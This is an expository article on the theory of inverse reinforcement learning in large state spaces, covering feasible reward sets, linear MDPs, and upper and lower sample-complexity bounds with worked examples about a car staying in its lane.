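# Inverse reinforcement learning in large state spaces: what can be learned efficiently, and how

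## What inverse reinforcement learning asks, and what counts as efficient

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score for each choice, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from behaviour, usually demonstrations by a skilled person or a good controller (the expert). *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms for this problem, intended both for teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and for finding out which reward a natural system optimises. Driving is a typical skill to teach this way. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) pointed out that a driver trades off many things at once, and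 that few people could specify exactly how much weight each should get, though most could show how to drive.

### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model for both problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. There are S states and A actions, and an episode lasts H steps, called the horizon. At step h the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). Given the current state and action, this probability doesn't depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. Each state-action pair has a reward r_h(s, a) at each step, here a number between −1 and 1.

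A policy π is a rule that assigns to every state and step a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and J^π(r) denotes its average when the agent follows π under the reward r. There is a second way to write this average, which Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, use throughout:

J^π(r) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h^π(s, a) · r_h(s, a),

where d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step h. The policy and the transitions fix the weights d, and the reward enters only as a multiplier. The optimal value J⋆(r) is the highest average return that any policy reaches, and a policy is optimal for r when J^π(r) = J⋆(r).

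Algorithms mostly work with values for individual states and actions. The value V_h^π(s) is the expected sum of rewards from step h onwards, starting in s and following π. The action value Q_h^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes a and then follows π. By the Bellman equation, Q_h^π(s, a) equals r_h(s, a) plus the average of V_{h+1}^π over the next state. Some papers replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. In their bounds, 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H.

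### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Suppose an expert follows a policy π^E that is optimal for some true reward r^E, and a learner tries to infer r^E from the expert's behaviour. Even a learner that knows π^E perfectly cannot recover r^E, because other rewards make the same policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions the simplest example, a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal for this reward, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour.

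Even if a rule excluded the all-zero reward, many different rewards would still fit the expert's behavior. If an expert choosing between a left road and a right road always goes left, every reward that scores left at least as high as right fits. A score of 1 for left and 0.99 for right fits, and so does 1 for left and −1 for right, but these lead to opposite conclusions about whether a detour to the right is acceptable. More demonstrations don't help, because they only confirm that the expert goes left. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy.

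*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) sorts the usual ways of handling the fact that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. Many methods add a rule for choosing one reward, such as the one under which the expert's policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Others ask for more information, such as demonstrations in several environments or comparisons between behaviours. A more recent line of theory tries to recover the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert is optimal. The rewards inferred from the same observed policy also depend on what is assumed about the expert. Because human demonstrators make mistakes, some papers allow the expert to fall short of the optimum by a bounded amount, and others assume the expert picks actions with some randomness.

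### What the learner may sample, and what it promises

The learner usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and how hard this is depends on its access to the environment. With generative access, it can choose any state and action and receive a random next state, as with a simulator that can start anywhere. With forward access, it can only run episodes from the start, so it has to find a way to a remote state before it can collect data there. With offline access, it has a fixed dataset and no further interaction, so results depend on coverage, which is how well the data represent the states and actions on which an estimate will be used. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical treatment and online teaching as settings where experiments on people have real consequences and no accurate simulator exists.

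Generative access is the most permissive of these. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that it nearly removes the difficulty of exploration in small problems, because a learner that queries all state-action pairs equally often does as well as possible. An impossibility result is therefore strongest when it holds even under generative access.

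Inverse reinforcement learning has two sample counts because the learner must estimate both what the expert does and how the environment behaves. The number of expert samples is τ^E, and these are normally trajectories from a dataset collected beforehand. The number of episodes the learner runs itself is τ. In this literature, "online" refers only to those episodes, in which the learner explores the environment freely while the set of demonstrations stays fixed. Some theorems also assume generative access to the expert, meaning that the learner can choose any state and see what the expert would do there.

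A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee means that the output lies within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample complexity is the number of samples that suffices, or that any method needs, to achieve this. For example, consider estimating the expert's average return under one fixed reward, where returns lie between −H and H. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, implies that 2H² log(2/δ)/ε² expert trajectories are enough, regardless of the number of states. For H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,950 trajectories.

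Lazzati and colleagues (2025) call an algorithm for the inverse problem efficient if it meets a PAC guarantee and neither of its sample counts depends on S. This is a minimum requirement, because a bound that doesn't depend on S can still be impractically large. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, in which a logging policy picks actions by coin toss and the analyst wants to evaluate a deterministic policy. Importance sampling, which reweights whole recorded trajectories, relies on those that match the deterministic policy at every step. Over H steps, that is one trajectory in 2^H, or roughly one in a million when H is 20. An analysis that assumes unlimited data hides this factor, so the bound has to show the dependence on the horizon and the other quantities as well as on ε and δ. Below, Õ hides only constants and logarithmic factors, and Ω marks a lower bound.

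Sample counts also leave out computing time. A method is statistically efficient if it needs only a modest amount of data to determine the answer, and computationally efficient if it computes the answer in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Statistical efficiency does not imply computational efficiency, and a proved example from reinforcement learning appears below.

### Why a bound that grows with S is useless

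An MDP is called tabular when the learner treats each state as a separate table entry, unrelated to the others. The limits of tabular reinforcement learning with forward access are well understood. Jin and colleagues quote them in terms of regret, the total return a learner loses relative to the optimal policy while it learns. Over T steps, the best achievable regret in the worst case is of order √(H²SAT). This means a learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes to bring its average loss per episode below ε. In the worst case, ten times as many states therefore require ten times as much data, whatever algorithm is used.

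This is tolerable for a board with a hundred squares. A helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of turn take twelve numbers to describe, and even a crude division of each into ten levels gives 10^12 states. At a hundred control decisions a second, visiting each state once would take more than three hundred years of flight. Driving is worse, because the state also includes the other vehicles. Both state spaces are actually continuous, so S is infinite and a bound proportional to S gives no guarantee. Lazzati and colleagues motivate their 2025 paper with driving and helicopter control, where careless exploration can also wreck the machine or hurt somebody.

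Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this problem with function approximation. The learner represents values with a function from a limited class, such as linear functions or neural networks, instead of a table, so that experience in one state informs its estimates for others. This sharing is necessary because the learner never visits most states in a large problem. Function approximation also allows for infinite state spaces. Jiang and Xie observe that once a finite-sample guarantee does not depend on the number of states S, extending it to continuous states is mostly a formality.

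However, proofs need some assumption about the environment as well as a flexible class of functions. In ordinary regression, it is usually enough that the class contains the right answer. Jiang and Xie stress that this is often not enough in reinforcement learning, because the learner cannot directly observe the values it wants to fit and builds its estimate for one step on its own estimate for the next.

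### Linear MDPs

The usual first assumption is the linear MDP. It supposes a known feature map φ that turns every state-action pair into a vector of d numbers. An MDP is linear in φ if, for every step h, there are an unknown vector θ_h of d numbers and d unknown signed measures μ_h = (μ_h¹, …, μ_h^d) over the states such that, for all s, a and s′,

p_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩ and r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩.

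The angle brackets denote the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. A signed measure resembles a probability distribution, except that its weights may be negative and need not add up to 1. The definition also requires that ‖φ(s, a)‖ ≤ 1 for every state-action pair, ‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d, and ‖|μ_h|(S)‖ ≤ √d, where |μ_h|(S) lists the total absolute weight of each of the d measures over the whole state space. Lazzati and colleagues use these bounds in both papers, while Jin and colleagues bound the plain totals μ_h(S) instead. Either way, the bounds fix a scale, without which "within ε" would have no definite meaning.

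A two-state example shows what the features do. A car is either in its lane or on the verge, and the driver either holds the wheel steady or turns it. The episode has two steps, with the same transitions and rewards at each, and d = 2. The first measure puts weight 0.9 on the lane and 0.1 on the verge, and the second puts 0.2 on the lane and 0.8 on the verge. With θ = (1, 0), the features determine the transition probabilities and rewards.

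| State | Action | Features φ | Chance of being in lane next | Reward | Optimal action value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Steady | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 1 | 1.95 |
| Lane | Turn | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Verge | Steady | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Verge | Turn | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.275 |

Each feature vector here gives the weights for mixing two basic kinds of move, one that mostly ends in the lane and one that mostly ends on the verge. A learner that has tried both actions in the lane often enough can predict what a turn on the verge will do without having driven there. If the model had a million more states but the features still had two entries, there would still be two basic moves to learn about at each step.

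The last column of the table is also linear in the features. At the second step, the best available reward is 1 in the lane and 0.5 on the verge. The first kind of move therefore leads to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average, and the second to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Adding θ gives the weights w = (1.95, 0.6), and every action value at step 1 is ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩. More generally, the reward in the Bellman equation is linear in φ by assumption, and the average next value is linear in φ for any next value function because the transition probabilities are linear in φ. So for every policy π and every step h, there is a vector w_h^π with Q_h^π(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), w_h^π⟩. To compare actions, a learner needs d numbers per step instead of SA.

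Jin and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that needs only forward access. After each episode, it works backwards from the last step. At every step it fits the weights by least squares to the observed reward plus the best estimated value at the next state, then adds a bonus to actions whose features point in directions where it has little data. In the next episode it takes the actions with the highest estimated value plus bonus, which leads it to explore where data is scarce. If the starting state is fixed, Õ(d³H⁴/ε²) samples are enough for it to find a policy within ε of the optimum with at least constant probability. Its running time is polynomial and also doesn't depend on S.

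The assumption is strong, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. Every tabular MDP satisfies it if each state-action pair has its own feature, but then d = SA. The assumption therefore helps only when there are few features, and someone has to know the right ones in advance. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) states it as a condition on the table of transition probabilities, which must have rank at most d and a column space that the learner already knows. If transitions and rewards are linear in the features only up to an error ζ, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues still works, but its guarantee worsens by Õ(ζdH²), and more data do not reduce that term. For 50 features, 20 steps and ζ = 0.001, ζdH² is 20. With rewards between 0 and 1, as in their paper, this equals the whole range of possible returns, so the guarantee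 is informative only when the linear fit is very close.

One weaker assumption is that the optimal values V⋆ and Q⋆ are linear in known features, with no condition on the transitions. The number of samples needed is then polynomial in d and does not depend on S, but computing a good policy may still take too long. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds a good policy under this assumption unless NP = RP, that is, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, as an MDP. Each state is a trial assignment, each action flips one variable in a clause that currently fails, and reaching the solution gives the large reward, so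 a good policy would solve the 3-SAT problem.

The same paper and its sequel, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023), also derived stronger bounds, up to exponential time, from the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI has since published a deterministic algorithm that solves 3-SAT in subexponential time, with a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That proof refutes the hypothesis, so the bounds derived from it lose their support, but the result that assumes NP ≠ RP is unaffected.

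Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore efficient in both senses for linear MDPs, partly because the learner doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities in full. The measures μ_h can have infinitely many degrees of freedom, and Jin and colleagues remark that no finite sample can fully determine the transition probabilities. Their algorithm estimates only how the transitions affect a small family of value functions, which is all it needs to find a good policy.

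In the inverse problem, the expert's policy is also unknown, and there are several possible outputs. The learner could return every reward that explains the expert, a measure of how well a proposed reward fits, one reward under some normalisation, the parameters θ_h of a linear reward, or a policy that performs as well as the expert's. Does the structure that makes reinforcement learning efficient in large state spaces also make inverse reinforcement learning efficient, and for which of these outputs?

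## The set of all rewards that explain an expert, in small state spaces

The first of these outputs, every reward that explains the expert, is the feasible set. Formally, it contains each reward r, with entries between −1 and 1, for which J^{π^E}(r) = J⋆(r). As Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, proved for deterministic experts, a reward belongs to this set exactly when

Q⋆_h(s, π^E_h(s)) ≥ Q⋆_h(s, a) for every action a

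at every state s and step h that the expert can reach. Here Q⋆ is the action value when the agent behaves optimally from the next step on. On the states the expert visits, then, the expert's action must have the highest optimal value. Elsewhere the reward may favour any action, as long as going there does not beat the expert's behaviour.

Earlier papers used a stricter definition. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the expert's action to be best in every state, including states the expert never reaches. The resulting set of rewards is smaller, unless the expert reaches every state at every step, in which case the two sets are the same.

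Ng and Russell had already written the stricter version as a list of linear inequalities. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues solved them in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the solution to a fixed horizon. A reward satisfies the inequalities exactly when it has the form

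r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_{s′} p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never takes a in s at step h]

for some function V with V_{H+1} = 0 and some A that is never negative. The bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. V_h(s) is the expert's value in state s, and A_h(s, a) is the loss from taking a instead of the expert's action. The V terms are an example of shaping, a change to the reward by a function of the state that leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Any choice of V and A gives a reward that fits, provided its entries stay between −1 and 1. The formula also shows that only the list of actions the expert takes matters, and not how often it takes each one, because an optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions.

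### The set as inequalities

This example uses the car from the linear MDP example, but the reward can be any table of eight numbers, one for each state, action and step. As before, a car in the lane has a 0.9 chance of being in the lane at the next step if it holds steady and a 0.2 chance if it turns. A car on the verge has a 0.2 chance of being in the lane at the next step if it holds steady and a 0.55 chance if it turns. The expert holds steady in the lane and turns on the verge. Its reward at step 2 is x in the lane and y on the verge.

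| Step | State | Condition for the expert's action to be best |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lane | r₂(lane, turn) ≤ x |
| 2 | Verge | r₂(verge, steady) ≤ y |
| 1 | Lane | r₁(lane, turn) − r₁(lane, steady) ≤ 0.7(x − y) |
| 1 | Verge | r₁(verge, steady) − r₁(verge, turn) ≤ 0.35(x − y) |

The feasible set is the part of an eight-dimensional cube that meets these four conditions. If every episode starts in the lane, the expert is never on the verge at step 1, so the last condition no longer applies under the definition of Lazzati and colleagues.

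Under the third condition, a reward can favour an action that the expert avoids. The factor 0.7 is the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, and x − y is the advantage of ending up in the lane. With x = 1 and y = 0, the reward for turning in the lane can be up to 0.7 higher than the reward for holding steady, and holding steady is still optimal. This matches the explicit form, where r₁(lane, steady) = V₁(lane) − 0.9 and r₁(lane, turn) = V₁(lane) − 0.2 − A, which differ by 0.7 − A.

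A maximum-margin rule would pick one reward from this set. Suppose the rule maximises the smallest gap in action value between the expert's action and the alternative. At step 2 the gap can be at most 2, and it reaches 2 in every state only if the reward is 1 for each expert action and −1 for each other action. Under this reward, being on the verge is exactly as good as being in the lane. In a car with different steering, it would train an agent to repeat the old movements wherever they led. A reward for being in the lane is also feasible, and it would train the agent to stay in the lane.

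Examples like this are one reason to keep the whole set and let the user choose a reward later, with more information. Another, from Lazzati and colleagues, is that a sample bound for a method with a built-in heuristic mixes the difficulty of the inverse problem with that of the heuristic, whereas a bound for the set reflects only the difficulty of the inverse problem. The drawback for the user is that the set still contains the all-zero reward, and someone has to choose in the end. Metelli and colleagues leave open how a guarantee for the set relates to a guarantee for the reward that a particular rule selects from it.

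### Measuring an error in a set

Metelli and colleagues measure the gap between two rewards by their largest difference in any entry. They measure the gap between two sets of rewards by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other. If the estimated set is at distance ε from the feasible set, it contains a reward within ε of every feasible reward, and no reward more than ε from the nearest feasible one. A policy optimal for a reward within ε of the true one loses at most 2Hε in value under the true reward.

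Sampling can achieve a small distance because small changes in the transition probabilities move the set only slightly. If the learner estimates 0.8 instead of 0.9 for staying in the lane, the 0.7 in the third condition becomes 0.6, and the boundary shifts by 0.1(x − y), which is at most 0.2. For a known expert, Metelli and colleagues prove that the distance between the true and estimated sets is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps h, of (H − h + 1) times the summed absolute error in the next-state probabilities. The proof substitutes the V and A of a feasible reward into the explicit form with the estimated transitions. The resulting reward may fall outside the range from −1 to 1. In a ten-step example with badly wrong transitions, an entry of 0 becomes −9. Rescaling the whole reward brings it back into range and at most doubles the error.

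Some popular restrictions on the reward destroy this stability. Suppose rewards may depend only on the state. The expert's action leads to state s₊ with probability ½ + ε/4 and otherwise to s₋, while the alternative leads to each with probability ½. The expert's choice is then optimal only if s₊ has at least as high a reward as s₋. If the learner estimates the first probability as ½ − ε/4, it concludes that s₋ must have at least as high a reward as s₊, and the true and estimated sets of rewards are at least 1 apart however small ε is. If rewards could also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action would bring the sets close together. Metelli and colleagues find the same problem when rewards must stay constant over time. If the expert's action must be better than the alternatives by a fixed margin, the estimated set can be empty.

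### How many samples the set takes

The main finite-state results differ in their access to the environment and in what their ε measures.

| Result | Access | What ε measures | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), upper bound | Generative, discounted rewards | Optimal action values, for one reference pair of rewards | Õ(γ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)) |
| Lindner and colleagues, upper bound | Forward | Value of the policy trained on the recovered reward, for one reference pair | Õ(H⁵SA/ε²) |
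| Metelli and colleagues, matching upper and lower bounds | Generative | Largest error in any entry, for the worst reward in either set | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)), up to logarithmic factors |

The last upper bound comes from an algorithm called US-IRL (uniform-sampling inverse reinforcement learning). In each round it draws one next state from every combination of state, action and step, and updates its estimates of the transition probabilities. It stops when a confidence bound on the resulting error falls below ε everywhere, and returns the feasible set of the estimated environment. The main theorem assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy, so all the samples are used to estimate the transition probabilities. With four actions, twenty steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula gives about 90 billion samples for a hundred states and about 7 trillion for a thousand.

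No other algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The proof of this lower bound uses two families of environments whose members are hard to tell apart. In both families the expert always takes the action a₀. The agent reaches one of many decision states at some step in roughly the first half of the episode, makes one choice that matters, and moves to a final state that it never leaves.

The log(1/δ) term comes from a family of problems with two final states. Every action leads to each of them with probability ½, except that one action, in one state and at one step, may raise the probability of one of them to ½ + ε′. The agent then collects rewards of up to 1 in absolute value for the rest of the episode, so this increase moves the boundary of the feasible set by order Hε′. To place the boundary within ε, the learner must detect increases of order ε/H, which takes on the order of (H²/ε²)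 log(1/δ) samples. The increase could be anywhere, so the learner must repeat the test for each of S states, A actions and H steps, for a total of order (H³SA/ε²) log(1/δ) samples. If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, which removes one factor of H.

For the second S, Metelli and colleagues let the number of final states grow with S. Action a₀ leads to all of them with equal probability. Each other action makes half of them more likely and half less likely, by a relative amount ε′. The number of clearly different patterns of more and less likely states grows exponentially with S. A reward that pays 1 or −1 in each final state according to the pattern adds up these small differences, so confusing two patterns again moves the set by order Hε′. Identifying the right pattern takes an amount of information proportional to S, and each sample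 supplies only about ε²/H². The learner therefore needs about SH²/ε² samples for every state, action and step, or H³S²A/ε² in all. This half of the proof requires at least 16 states and 131 steps.

The extra factor arises because the guarantee must hold for every reward in the set. For one reward fixed in advance, the learner only has to estimate the average of V_{h+1} over the next states, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in that average without any dependence on S. But the set may contain a reward whose V_{h+1} is high where the learner has overestimated the next-state probabilities and low where it has underestimated them. The learner therefore has to estimate the whole next-state distribution accurately, and the number of samples this requires grows with the number of possible next states.

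This also explains why the earlier upper bounds in the table contain S rather than S². They give a weaker guarantee, because they fix one reference reward in the true set and one in the estimated set and measure only how far each is from the other set. Metelli and colleagues object that this problem is easier, since the estimate need not be good for the other rewards. They also object that the rewards recovered by AceIRL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, need not stay within any fixed bound, so ε has no fixed scale.

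AceIRL can still plan its own exploration without a simulator that starts in any state, which US-IRL cannot do. Part of its bound also adapts to the problem, because it depends on how far other actions fall short of the best one under the feasible reward nearest to the estimate. In Lindner and colleagues' experiments, it was the most sample-efficient method without generative access, provided it ran few enough episodes between updates. Metelli and colleagues extend their lower bound to forward access too, but there they have to weight errors by how often a policy can visit a state, because no learner can guarantee accuracy in every entry when some states are almost unreachable.

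### Fixed datasets

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study offline datasets in which a behaviour policy, possibly the expert's own, generates the states and the expert supplies the actions. They estimate a reward mapping, which assigns to each pair (V, A) the reward that the explicit form produces from it. They measure the error of an estimated mapping by giving it and the true mapping the same pair, comparing the values that the two resulting rewards assign to a policy, and taking the worst case over pairs. Their lower bound relies on the same mechanism that produced the second S. They choose a V proportional to the difference between two transition patterns, which makes the true mappings for the two patterns so different that no single estimate is close to both. They also prove that the learned rewards transfer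 to another environment if it is similar enough to the original.

Their guarantee depends on the dataset's coverage. Lazzati and colleagues point out that this work keeps the every-state definition, under which a dataset cannot determine the set of rewards unless it covers the whole space. With partial coverage, the method of Zhao and colleagues returns rewards that make the expert nearly optimal, and only when the behaviour policy is close enough to the expert's. Yet anyone who has seen the expert's actions can construct a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal by assigning 0 to those actions and −1 to all others.

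Data from a behaviour policy can identify the transitions only where that policy goes, so many environments remain consistent with even an infinite dataset. Lazzati and colleagues therefore bracket the feasible set between two others. Rewards that are feasible in all of these environments form a subset of the true feasible set, and rewards that are feasible in at least one form a superset. Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest subset and superset that a learner can recover from such data.

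In the car example, suppose episodes start in the lane and no driver in the dataset ever turned there at step 1. The chance of staying in the lane after a turn could then be anything from 0 to 1. With x = 1 and y = 0, the true condition allows the reward for turning to be up to 0.7 higher than the reward for holding steady. The subset must cover the case where turning always keeps the car in the lane, so it requires the reward for turning to be at least 0.1 lower. The superset allows it to be up to 0.9 higher. If the behaviour policy tried the turn often enough, both limits would converge to 0.7.

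Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for estimating the bracket, both of which assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes the expert's action wherever the expert goes. IRLO inserts the estimated transitions directly. Its need for behaviour data is of order

(H³Z/ε²) · log(1/δ) · (log(1/δ) + S_max),

plus a term for seeing the rarest combination that the behaviour policy reaches. Z counts the combinations of state, action and step within that policy's reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it reaches at any one step. Coverage has replaced the size of the whole space, but in the worst case Z is SAH and S_max is S. The error measure is also more lenient than that of US-IRL, because it averages over the behaviour policy's own visits wherever that policy goes.

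PIRLO, the other algorithm, considers all transition probabilities within a margin of error around the estimate. With high probability its subset then contains only feasible rewards, and its superset contains all of them. This adds a term to the amount of data required, of order H⁶/ε² divided by the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any of the expert's state-action pairs. With these two sets, PIRLO can classify a reward proposed by another method as feasible, infeasible or undecided on the data so far. The check takes time of order HS²A log S, and Lazzati and colleagues ran it on highway driving data with a few human-readable rewards.

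If the only data are demonstrations by a deterministic expert, the learner can certify only rewards that give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. It can never certify rewards under which the expert gives up something now for a later gain, and these are the rewards that distinguish inverse reinforcement learning from copying the expert.

### A lower bound for separable problems

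An older lower bound, of order S log S, seems to be much smaller. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) derives it for problems with two actions, discounted rewards that depend only on the state, and a known expert policy. The problems are also β-strictly separable, meaning that under some reward whose absolute entries sum to 1, the expert's action in every state leads to next states whose expected value is at least β higher than the other action's.

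Metelli and colleagues build a family of S such problems, each with a reward that fits it and none of the others. The learner sees one trajectory and has to identify which problem it came from. Each transition provides information of order 1/S, and identifying one of S problems takes information of order log S, so any method is wrong at least half the time on a trajectory much shorter than S log S steps. They describe the bound as a number of trajectories, but the theorem bounds the length of a single trajectory. With a hundred states, the bound is 47 steps.

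This bound and the H³S²A/ε² above are for different tasks, so they do not conflict. Komanduru and Honorio require the learner to pick the right member of a finite list, whereas Metelli and colleagues require it to find every boundary of a continuous set to within ε. The margin β also shrinks roughly as S^(−3/2) in the construction, so the bound does not show how the number of samples needed grows with S at a fixed margin. Adjusting ε cannot translate one result into the other either, because under restrictions such as state-only rewards and fixed margins, a small error in the transitions can change the feasible set completely. Komanduru and Honorio support their bound with simulations. In an environment with seven states and seven actions, all five methods they tried succeeded in fewer than half the trials when the number of samples was near or below the predicted limit.

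### Learning the expert's action state by state

Most of the samples in these bounds go into estimating the transitions. Learning the expert's policy takes few samples if the expert is deterministic, but can take many if it randomises. In Metelli and colleagues' analysis, a learner with generative access to a deterministic expert needs one query for each state and step, or SH in all. If the expert randomises between equally good actions, the learner has to discover every action the expert ever takes, because missing one can put the estimated set of rewards at a distance of 1 from the true one. When the expert takes each of its actions with probability at least π_min, this requires on the order of SH log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) queries, and no method can improve on that order. The number goes to infinity as π_min approaches 0.

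The other methods also need data on the expert's action in every relevant state. AceIRL must first reach those states by running episodes. IRLO and PIRLO need demonstrations that pass through every state the expert can reach. If the expert enters some state in one trajectory out of a thousand, the learner needs about 3,000 trajectories to see that state with 95% probability. The formula for this requirement contains no S and no ε, but the number of trajectories can still grow with the number of states, because an expert that spreads evenly over N states at some step visits each of them at that step in one trajectory out of N.

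All these methods use a table with a separate entry for each state, so the expert's action in one state provides no information about its action in another. The number of expert samples they need therefore grows with the number of states the expert may visit. Lazzati and colleagues, in their paper on large state spaces, prove that this is still true when transitions are linear.

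## Why that set cannot be learned efficiently in large state spaces

A linear MDP links the transition probabilities and rewards of different states through the features, but it does not restrict which actions the expert takes. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues use this to prove that any algorithm that learns the feasible set with a PAC guarantee must sample the expert's action at least S times on some linear MDP with S states, where S can be arbitrarily large.

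Most of the assumptions make the learner's task easier. The expert is deterministic, and the learner may query it in any state. The features are known, and the reward must be linear in them, which leaves far fewer candidates than a table of rewards would. The error can be any metric on sets of rewards. Other conditions make the task harder. The learner doesn't know the expert's policy in advance, the guarantee must hold for every expert, and the output must be close to the whole feasible set.

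### One deviating state

The hard problems in the proof have a single step, so there are no transitions to learn. Every state has two actions, a₁ and a₂, and a positive probability of being the starting state. The only feature equals 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. A linear reward is therefore θ for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in every state, for some θ between −1 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning is trivial here, because the sign of θ determines the best action in every state.

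The proof compares S + 1 experts. One always plays a₁. Each of the others plays a₂ in one state of its own and a₁ everywhere else.

If the expert always plays a₁, a reward is feasible when θ ≥ 0, so the feasible set is the interval from 0 to 1. If the expert deviates in just one state s_i, that state requires θ ≤ 0 while the others still require θ ≥ 0, so the feasible set contains only θ = 0, the zero reward.

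Under the largest-entry distance from the tabular results, these two sets are 1 apart, because θ = 1 belongs to one of them and the other contains only 0. They are still 1 apart under the milder distance of Lazzati and colleagues (2024), which averages the reward error over the states and actions a policy visits and takes the policy with the largest average. Sharing parameters across states makes ordinary reinforcement learning efficient, but here all states share the same θ, so a deviation in s_i changes which rewards are allowed everywhere. In a table, it would change only the condition for s_i.

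If a learner has not queried s_i, the expert that deviates there and the expert that never deviates give it the same answers. No output can be less than 0.5 away from both experts' feasible sets, so the learner must be wrong about at least one expert. Samples from the environment don't help, because all the experts act in the same environment.

### What a randomised learner can skip

The published proof's conclusion that fewer than S queries are never enough is slightly too strong for a learner that picks states at random and is allowed to fail with probability δ.

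Suppose such a learner queries m states. Averaged over the S possible positions of the deviation, it misses the deviating state with probability at least 1 − m/S. After a miss, it acts exactly as it would with the expert that never deviates, and in that case it must return something close to the interval with probability at least 1 − δ. Its average failure rate on the deviating experts is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − m/S). Since this may not exceed δ,

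m ≥ S(1 − 2δ)/(1 − δ).

A simple strategy achieves this bound, up to rounding. The learner queries m random states and returns the zero reward if it ever sees a₂. Otherwise it returns the zero reward with probability δ and the interval with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, it must query 94.7% of the states, or about 947,000 out of a million. For δ = 1/3, half the states are enough, and for δ below 1/(S + 1), it must query every state. For any fixed δ below one half, the number of queries required is therefore of order S, which is how the 2024 paper states the theorem.

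Recorded demonstrations are less convenient than queries because the learner can't choose the states. If all starting states are equally likely, the same strategy needs about S log((1 − δ)/δ) demonstrations, or 2.9 million for a million states and δ = 0.05.

### When linear rewards leave nothing to learn

With more than one feature, whether any informative reward remains is a question of geometry. At each step h, the optimal action values in a linear MDP are ⟨φ(s, a), w_h⟩, with one vector w_h for all states. The expert is optimal only if

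⟨φ(s, a^E) − φ(s, a), w_h⟩ ≥ 0

for every state s it reaches, every action a^E it takes there and every action a it avoids. All these difference vectors must therefore lie on the same side of a hyperplane through the origin. If no nonzero w_h achieves this at any step, all optimal action values are zero, and the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

Lazzati and colleagues' version of this condition is not quite right. They pool the features of the expert's actions from all states into one set and the features of the avoided actions into another, then ask whether a hyperplane separates the two sets. Suppose the expert's action has feature 0.3 and the avoided action has 0 in one state, and in another state they have 1 and 0.6. No threshold separates {0.3, 1} from {0, 0.6}, yet any positive θ makes the expert's action better in both states. The condition should compare actions within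 each state, as the inequality above does.

Their two examples are correct under either version. Both have two states and one step, and the expert plays a₁ in each state. The table adds the counterexample.

| Feature of a₁ and a₂ in state 1 | Feature of a₁ and a₂ in state 2 | Differences | Feasible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | +1, +1 | Every θ ≥ 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | +1, −1 | Only θ = 0 |
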